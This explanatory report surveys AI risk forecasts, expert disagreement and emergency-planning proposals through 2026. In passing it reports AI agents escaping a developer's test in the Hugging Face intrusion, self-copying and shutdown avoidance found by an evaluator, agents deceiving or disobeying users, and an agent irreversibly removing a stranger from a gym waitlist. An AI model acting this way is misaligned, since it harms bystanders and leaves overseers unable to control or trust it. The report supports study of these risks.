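According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, the British government has published five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a take-off. It wants departments to use them as a shared baseline. Using five scenarios rather than one makes it less likely that every department will overlook the same risk, provided that departments test their plans against the less comfortable scenarios.

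### What 272 experts expected

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed a more specialised group of 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and reading the reasons can remove disagreements that arise only because people understood a question differently.

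The study had three rounds and covered 24 kinds of risk from AI. Experts estimated severity only for risks in their own field. They divided their probability among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. The table gives the panel's average estimates for the five risks it considered most severe.

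| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new safeguards are adopted. With practical safeguards, they still gave every risk at least a 5% chance. Environmental harm, inequality and three of the risks in the table remained above 10%.

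These figures are less alarming than they look, because the study's two thresholds for a catastrophe, a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, were not equally severe. American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths as bad as a loss of more than $10 trillion. A single very destructive hurricane can cause more than $100 billion in losses, so an expert could think a "catastrophe" fairly likely without expecting anything close to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different harms in mind.

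An average can also hide a split. If a fifth of a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50% and everyone else puts it at 2%, the average is 11.6%, although most of the panel thinks the catastrophe is very unlikely.

It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 risks as if they were unrelated. If each had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85,

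or 85%. If they would all happen together or not at all, it would be 10%. The experts did not estimate this combined figure, and the truth probably lies between the two.

The order of the five risks means little, since their severity scores differ by only 0.05. The researchers got a clearer view of priorities by asking every expert to name the three risks that worried them most, in or out of their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of experts chose them, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance on AI came 8th, although it had ranked 20th for severity. The experts rated most risks as serious when there was no limit on how many they could rate that way, but they disagreed about which were most worrying when they had to choose.

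The experts agreed more about responsibility, assigning most of it to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors. They rated companies that supply computing power among the least vulnerable and assigned them comparatively little responsibility.

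The EU's AI Act also makes developers responsible. That approach suits dangerous capabilities, which developers can test for, better than it suits competition or concentration of power. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit, and no company has much reason to limit its own power. The experts gave concentration of power an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the EU's Code does not require every provider to assess it.

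The results of this study and the Forum's survey conflict less than they seem to, because the Forum's respondents compared AI with wars and trade disputes, while the experts compared risks from AI with one another. Someone could believe that AI has a 20% chance of causing losses of $100 billion and still worry more about a war. But people who specialise in AI risk may be more worried than other experts to begin with. Saeri and colleagues accept that biases may have inflated the estimates. They describe the estimates as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows a difference as large as that between 20% and 2%.

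### Normal technology or an intelligence explosion

Experts also disagree because they have different mental models of how AI will develop. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe one in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process of organisations changing how they work. Factory owners needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades, and most slowly where mistakes can kill people.

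On this view, ordinary remedies will mostly work. Improving email filters, for example, is a better defense against criminals who use AI to write fraudulent emails than trying to build a model that can never write one. Narayanan and Kapoor take inequality, concentrated power and the loss of public trust seriously. They want governments to make society more resilient, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

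The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published its scenario *AI 2027* in the same month. Its model centres on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. If the loop became fast enough, an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The group's forecasts have moved several times. In April 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, brought forward his estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

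Forecasters' AI timelines became much shorter in November. All the forecasters who contributed to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

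Their main new evidence came from METR. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that means AI alone multiplies the pace by

2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.7.

The figure would be about 1.2 at one end of METR's range, which would be a modest improvement in productivity, and about 2.4 at the other, which would suggest that the feedback loop is well under way.

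Forecasts of when AI will automate coding are also sensitive to the assumed growth rate. The method that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead prefer in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) starts from the speed-up u that AI gives software engineers, and assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level expected of full automation. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI now makes engineers 3 times as fast and full automation corresponds to 33 times. Then u − 1 has to grow from 2 to 32, which takes four doublings. If each takes four months, full automation is 16 months away. If each takes nine months, it is three years away. A forecaster with only a few noisy measurements could easily mistake one doubling time for the other.

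Outsiders cannot check much of METR's evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important data because it might help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. A sceptic complained that the report was "missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is among those most alarmed, also called for far more concrete evidence. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks forecasters were broadly right to shorten their timelines after the METR report, and that many should have done so months earlier, but he worries that some are now overreacting.

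### What 2026 says about the two models

The normal-technology model implies that over the next two years most organisations will adopt AI gradually, employment will shift without collapsing, and familiar defences will stop most attacks. The AI Futures Project expects that in 2027 at least one company will be able to do without human researchers, after which AI would improve much faster than institutions could adapt.

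Much of the evidence from 2026 fits the normal-technology model. Few financial firms let AI trade by itself. Studies of employment found some harm to young workers but no general loss of jobs. The attackers that Britain's cyber agency observed in the autumn mostly exploited weak passwords and badly configured systems, which organisations already know how to fix. AI use also remains uneven. The World Economic Forum reports that 27% of working-age people in North America use it, three times the share in sub-Saharan Africa.

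But this evidence hardly favors either model. In the AI Futures Project's account, AI transforms research inside a few companies before it transforms the rest of the economy, so both models predict roughly the slow adoption seen in 2026. As in the dispute over airborne viruses, an observation that two theories predict about equally well should hardly change anyone's mind. Rising test scores don't favor either model much, because Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI methods can improve quickly.

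The AI Futures Project and normal-technology advocates do disagree about the pace of research inside the leading companies, and METR's estimate supports the AI Futures Project. How strongly it does so depends on data that few people have seen. The evidence will be clearer by the end of 2027. If the leading companies still need their human researchers, and nobody has deliberately slowed them down, the November forecast will have been wrong. If AI has taken over the research, normal-technology advocates could still argue that hospitals and factories will change slowly, but they would have to explain why much more capable AI would not help these places change faster.

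In November 2025 the AI Futures Project published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which members of both camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it became far more capable, and that a system that powerful would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about timing. They can still interpret the same event differently, though. One camp can see the intrusion into Hugging Face as a containment failure that better engineering can prevent, and the other as an early case of the loss of control that *AI 2027* describes.

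### Why discussion does not bring experts together

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether experts can resolve such disagreements through discussion. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. Some were specialists, and 89 were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in forecasting contests. Participants discussed their reasons in teams for months and could win money for persuasive arguments.

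AI specialists and superforecasters hardly converged. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave about 2% and 0.4%. According to Saeri and colleagues, participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Their own panel's estimates were far higher, but the panel's threshold was a million people, while a tenth of humanity is 800 million.

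The institute's smaller follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other.

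One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point on average. METR's 2026 finding about agents that could plausibly copy themselves supports part of a positive answer, but the study suggests that even a complete one would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

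To move from 0.12% to 10%, a sceptic would need evidence about 90 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. A laboratory finding that AI can copy itself is much weaker evidence, because sceptics can accept it and still expect people to contain the system. Denzau and North's theory would predict such lasting disagreement.

The groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human wellbeing. As in the two essays, the disagreement was more about how soon AI would become dangerous than about whether it could.

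Some of the tournament's forecasts can now be checked, and those that predicted faster progress have been more accurate. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025, sooner than either group thought likely. This result weakens any forecast of low risk that depends on slow progress, but it does not test the sceptics' belief that people would keep capable AI under control.

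### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics often argue that catastrophic forecasts distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and disinformation. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis to fit a preferred result.

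Researchers randomly assigned people to read different news headlines about AI. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic threat, some focused on its immediate effects on society, and others stressed its benefits. Participants then rated how worried they were about various risks. If catastrophic warnings distract people from present harms, those who read the warnings should have worried less about these harms than those who did not.

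The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Because the headlines were assigned at random, differences between the groups are good evidence of the headlines' effect. However, reading a few headlines is much weaker exposure than months of news coverage, so the experiments cannot rule out a slower effect.

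The survey results also do not show that warnings leave institutions' attention unchanged. A survey respondent can give every danger the highest score without lowering any other score, but an inspector assigned to biological weapons for the day cannot also study biased hiring. If the EU's 36-person unit for evaluating AI models moved 12 people to loss of control, 24 would remain for everything else, even if the staff cared about present harms as much as before.

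Expert surveys impose a mild version of this constraint. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues could call most of the 24 risks severe, but could name only three as their main concerns. Limiting them to three, which is closer to how a budget works, produced a different ranking.

Some evidence also suggests that institutions drop one subject as they concentrate on another. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Critics fear this kind of choice between harms. But the government presented the change as a turn towards national security and crime, and it was courting AI companies at the time, so warnings of human extinction may have had little to do with it.

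To test whether warnings about catastrophic AI crowd out work on present harms, researchers could compare agencies that received a prominent warning with similar ones that did not, and count the staff, meetings and money each gave to present harms before and afterwards. They would also have to check whether total budgets grew, because an agency that hires ten people to study loss of control and keeps everyone who studies discrimination gives discrimination a smaller share of its attention without doing less work on it.

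## Plans for an AI emergency

People can disagree about how likely an AI disaster is and still agree on who should do what if one begins. Several groups have therefore looked to past emergencies for measures that governments and companies could prepare now. Most of these plans depend on officials recognising an AI emergency and drawing the right lesson from it, but events in 2026 gave reason to doubt that they would do either.

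### Rules that follow disasters

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible for now. The United States and China put national advantage first, smaller powers want access to the technology, and private investment far exceeds regulators' budgets. They argue that lasting rules rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a systemic failure, once governments stand to lose more from inaction than from cooperation.

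After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, governments agreed to binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. They already had a place to negotiate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The 2008 financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues credit four conditions for the financial response: the crisis hurt every major economy at once, experts understood its causes, capable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly.

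Experts probably didn't understand the causes so well at the time. The Federal Reserve's policy committee showed little sign of recognizing a serious meltdown even after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and experts gained much of their understanding in the two years before Congress passed its reforms.

The other two cases produced fewer international rules. In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises, but no international body had the authority to do the same. COVID-19 did far more harm, yet governments argued about where the virus came from and whom to blame, and they made few lasting arrangements for the next global emergency.

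These cases do not show that lasting rules usually follow failure. Wilkinson and colleagues chose them because each was a crisis, which excluded rules that arose without one. Even so, the paper includes an agreement to phase down a group of refrigerant gases, which no disaster forced governments to sign. American diplomats had drafted it years before governments adopted it at Kigali in 2016. The EU also passed its AI Act without an AI disaster.

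The evidence suggests that a crisis speeds up what institutions have already prepared. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre existed before WannaCry, and states had developed UN norms for behaviour in cyberspace by 2015.

### What Chatham House would prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues want diplomats to draft treaties in modules now, so that after an AI-assisted biological attack they could use the part on biological weapons without the part on finance. The drafts would include "red lines", levels of risk that trigger an agreed response. Under their plan, governments would give their AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, set up teams of experts who could work across borders, and open private channels like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. Developers would build in ways to shut down their models. After an incident, several countries would investigate together,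 to avoid another dispute like the one over the origin of COVID-19.

The plan also calls for emergency powers that take effect under conditions defined beforehand, with limits set by the courts. Defining the conditions beforehand lets outsiders check whether a danger meets them. They could not do this when American officials ordered the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026, because the officials had published no threshold for such an order.

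Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "second-best" because agreeing on rules before a crisis would be better. The two approaches conflict little, since a draft treaty is useful whether or not a disaster prompts governments to sign it.

### Plans that fit together

AI companies publish policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and barely explain how different organisations would work together if prevention failed.

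Suppose a faulty model starts corrupting hospital records. Its developer plans to shut it down, and the hospitals plan to switch to a rival's model. But the rival plans to turn away new customers during an emergency to keep its own service running. Each plan is sensible on its own, but together they leave the hospitals without a model.

Mengesha would copy three arrangements from other fields:

- Agreed notification. The International Health Regulations oblige countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time.
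- Compatible procedures. The IAEA's scale for nuclear incidents lets officials in different countries understand a report without first debating its terms.
- Standing venues. In the United States, a designated agency for each infrastructure sector regularly brings together the companies that run it.

A "Scenario Response Registry" would apply these ideas to AI. A public authority would choose scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a statement of what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. A reviewer could then spot the hospitals' problem before anyone was in danger. Participants might also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act as promised.

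The health regulations show that notifying people of a danger does not ensure that they respond. WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020, but the British government still lost all of February, when it could have been preparing. The registry goes further because organisations would plan their response in advance, though Mengesha accepts that they might file impressive plans they could not or would not carry out. Companies also have reason to resist the registry, since they would pay for the preparations while everyone shared the benefit.

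### Different lessons from one disaster

A disaster can prompt reform without showing which reform is needed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also study Chernobyl, but draw a different lesson from it than Wilkinson and colleagues. They emphasise that Soviet leaders had rushed the construction of reactors and that managers delayed a safety test into the night to keep factories supplied with power. On their account, the accident came from interactions between parts that worked as designed. People who blame Soviet secrecy will want rules on notification, and those who blame the operators will want better training, but neither reform would have slowed the rush to build reactors.

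Kroll and colleagues find six problems that recur in disasters and in AI companies: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, reluctance to hear bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and a habit of passing responsibility down to operators and users. They argue that people usually knew about the hazard beforehand. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, and its risk department then changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

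People also drew different lessons from the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI called it unprecedented and stressed what its models could now do, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that talk of "rogue" AI encourages groupthink, because the agents were pursuing a task people had given them with a badly designed reward. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) saw a foreseeable failure of voluntary safety practices and wanted enforceable standards.

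These accounts of the incident are partly compatible, but they lead to different policies. Wider access to capable models, for example, would help defenders but might also help attackers. Khlaaf's point about the reward is sound, but a badly specified goal is one way people could lose control of an AI system. Kroll and colleagues would probably look first at the company that reduced its models' safeguards for the test. They reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself because they think this idea distracts from the organisations that build and use AI.

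Wilkinson and colleagues recommend planning in advance to present an AI crisis to the public as a shared international threat, which could speed up cooperation. But if officials settle on an explanation before they know the cause, they may interpret the evidence to fit it, as analysts did with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

### Would a warning shot change anything?

Researchers who worry about AI call a frightening but survivable failure a "warning shot". The AI researcher Nate Soares doubted that one would help much, because even COVID-19 had not persuaded governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous (So8res, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, LessWrong forum, 2022).

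Daniel Kokotajlo replied that COVID-19 was only one example, and that governments sometimes fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Others pointed to the treaties on chemical weapons and ozone-destroying gases, and to the slow spread of nuclear weapons. But one participant recalled research suggesting that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, which is not true of AI. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah placed their hopes in AI developers and researchers rather than governments.

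Two participants put numbers on the question. Thomas Larsen gave a warning shot less than a 10% chance of happening. If it did, he gave an 80% chance that people would put more effort into safety and less into capability, and a 70% chance that this would be enough. That comes to at most

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.06.

Eli Lifland thought a warning shot 75% likely. He gave a 50% chance that safety advocates would have a good plan for it, a 35% chance that they would have the influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that the plan would turn a disaster into a good outcome. His total was

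0.75 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.007.

If the Hugging Face intrusion counts as a warning shot, the first number in each calculation becomes 1. Larsen's result rises to 56% and Lifland's only to about 0.9%, so their main disagreement was about how people would respond.

The response so far has been active but modest. Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) reports that members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI". Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over safety that same week, so the intrusion was not senators' only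 concern. It adds that a Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards in 2024, but Congress did little in response.

At a hearing on 30 September, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senator Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

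OpenAI also paused the training of powerful models for two weeks, according to the Russian magazine Profile. The pause fits Hubinger and Shah's view that developers would react, but Larsen predicted a much larger response, with OpenAI moving most of its resources into safety research.

### Failures that leave no second chance

A warning shot can help only if it comes before the catastrophe and leaves enough time to act. Suppose serious but survivable AI failures happen on average once every two years and a catastrophe once every fifty, independently of each other. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is

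0.02 / (0.5 + 0.02) ≈ 0.04,

or 4%. If governments then need five years to agree on new rules and enforce them, the chance of a catastrophe during those years is nearly 10%. In this example, slow reform is more dangerous than the lack of a warning.

These invented rates stay constant, but the real danger may grow as models improve. A small failure may also teach developers to prevent only small failures. If developers catch a weak system trying to deceive them, they can fix whatever gave it away, but a more capable system might not make the same mistake. Mengesha adds that nuclear and health authorities learned to cooperate through decades of practice, and that AI failures may be too severe and too fast for institutions to learn that way.

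Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a guide for policymakers, includes a useful question for anyone who wants to wait for more evidence: do they expect it to arrive before the chance to act has gone? Its framework divides risk into threat (who might act, and why), vulnerability and consequence. In the simplest version, an attack with a 20% chance of being attempted in a year, a 10% chance of succeeding and a cost of £1 billion has an expected cost of

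0.2 × 0.1 × £1 billion = £20 million.

Halving any of the three numbers halves the result. People who think AI is mostly hype and people who expect superintelligence will disagree about the threat, but both can support backup systems that reduce the consequences. The guide also recommends tracking a few early signs, such as how long AI can work unaided and how much AI research it does, and deciding beforehand how the government would respond to each.

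Backups can't help after a failure that nobody survives, so the money for that kind of risk has to go into prevention. Mengesha agrees that prevention comes first. The case for emergency plans is strongest for the many failures that would be terrible but leave people able to respond.

### Recognising an emergency

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and workplace software began to fail. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the outage lasted about a day and reached 74 countries and territories. On 13 November, a network fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and the National Security Agency also had failures the next day.

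Many people suspected that AI or a cyberattack had caused the outages. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that there had been an attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). The known causes differed. Microsoft traced its outage to a bug it had introduced in July, which left more than 80% of one group of servers unresponsive, while the aviation fault followed the replacement of a router (PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment*).

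The researcher Rohit Krishnan calculated that this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013, as TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) reported. Such a run can still happen by chance. If unrelated major outages occur on average m times a week, the chance of exactly k in a given week is

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!.

If outages average one a week, the chance of five or more in a given week is about 0.4%, so two or three such weeks are likely over 13 years (676 weeks). If outages average one a fortnight, there would probably be no such weeks. To judge whether a cluster is suspicious, an official therefore needs a good record of ordinary outages.

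AI played an indirect part in at least one case. It had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to install fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said this patching had caused the NSA's outage. No AI system had malfunctioned or attacked anyone, so a plan triggered only by harm from an AI system would not have applied. But a plan triggered by any outage linked to AI, however remotely, would be used far too often.

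People's recent worries also affected how they interpreted the outages. When Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services failed in October 2025, campaigners blamed dependence on a few suppliers and asked the Federal Trade Commission to review the market, according to CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder*. A year later, Senator Mark Warner called the new failures a "wake-up call" about AI, though he also thought they were probably side effects of efforts to make systems safer. Dependence on a few suppliers was still a problem in 2026, and it explains better than AI does why a single bug at Microsoft affected so many countries.

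### Counting losses of control

Users might report some early signs of an AI emergency. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs with British government funding, looks for such reports on the social network X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. The team searches for posts about AI systems that deceive or disobey people, and keeps those with a screenshot of the conversation or a link to it. It scores each report out of nine, removes duplicates, and counts the reports that score at least five.

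Researchers identified 698 incidents of "scheming" or related behaviour in 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026. Scheming is when an AI system secretly pursues a goal its users or developers do not share, while related behaviour includes openly ignoring an instruction. None of the incidents was catastrophic. The monthly number of incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts discussing such behaviour grew by a factor of only 1.7, so increased discussion alone does not explain the rise.

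The July 2026 count was more than 300, almost twice June's, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). In one case, an AI agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class in Australia to give its user the place. The agent apologised but could not undo the removal.

The monthly count depends on four things:

count = uses of AI × rate of misbehaviour × chance that someone notices × chance that they post about it.

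If people used AI agents 40% more in July than in June and were 40% more likely to post about a problem, the Observatory's count would nearly double (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96), even if the agents behaved as before. People may plausibly have posted more, because news of the Hugging Face intrusion broke in July. The Observatory probably misses most incidents, since most of its reports come from software developers and many other users never post on X. It would also miss a system that deceived people successfully, so a falling count could mean that AI had become either more honest or better at hiding what it did.

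Other sources have different gaps. TIME reports that growing press interest explains part of the rise in recorded AI incidents, and that EU and Californian law require developers to report only the most serious incidents. The OECD's monitor, which is based on news stories, recorded July's 300 incidents as a single machine-written entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). EU reports can take 2 to 15 days, but an emergency team may need information within hours.

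The most useful early evidence is probably inside the companies. OpenAI staff had noticed worrying behaviour among its most advanced agents weeks before the intrusion, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, which cites The Guardian. The Observatory wants companies to monitor serious incidents and disclose them (The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026)). Disclosure would work better with a common severity scale. Without one, a queue-jumping gym agent and an agent loose in a hospital network could each be recorded simply as one incident. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) takes a first step by distinguishing degrees of loss of control.

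### What institutions have already tried

Mengesha's registry is still a proposal, but institutions have tried several of the other ideas. Notification has had mixed results. The European Commission learned of some incidents from the press despite the EU's reporting rules. By September 2026, the United States and China had not agreed on which AI accidents to report to each other.

The American order in June was an unplanned test of an emergency shutdown. It showed that a developer can switch off a model on its own computers within hours, but the test was easy because few services yet depended on such a new model.

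Wilkinson and colleagues recommend exercises, which Chatham House has used to make participants think about the wider effects of their decisions. But British officials did not finish acting on many of the lessons from their pandemic exercises, and they never rehearsed for a new disease at pandemic scale. An AI exercise in which a criminal gang starts the emergency would likewise leave officials unprepared for AI agents that escaped from a developer's own test.

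Inviting critics does not ensure that they influence a decision. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the disagreement was only a procedure. Engineers who sincerely believed it was unsafe to launch the space shuttle Challenger in the cold repeatedly warned their managers before it exploded in 1986, but they lacked the power to stop the launch.

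Large technology companies have had more success with a commitment made in advance, called an error budget. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If failures use up those minutes, the engineers responsible for reliability can delay new features until the service is stable again. Managers accept the limit before they know whose product it will delay, which makes it harder to dispute later. They can usually override it, but must then explain why in a formal review. Error budgets work partly because companies lose money when their services fail. However, a developer may lose money by delaying a dangerous model, and Kroll and colleagues think the pressure in such cases has to come from outside, for example from regulators.
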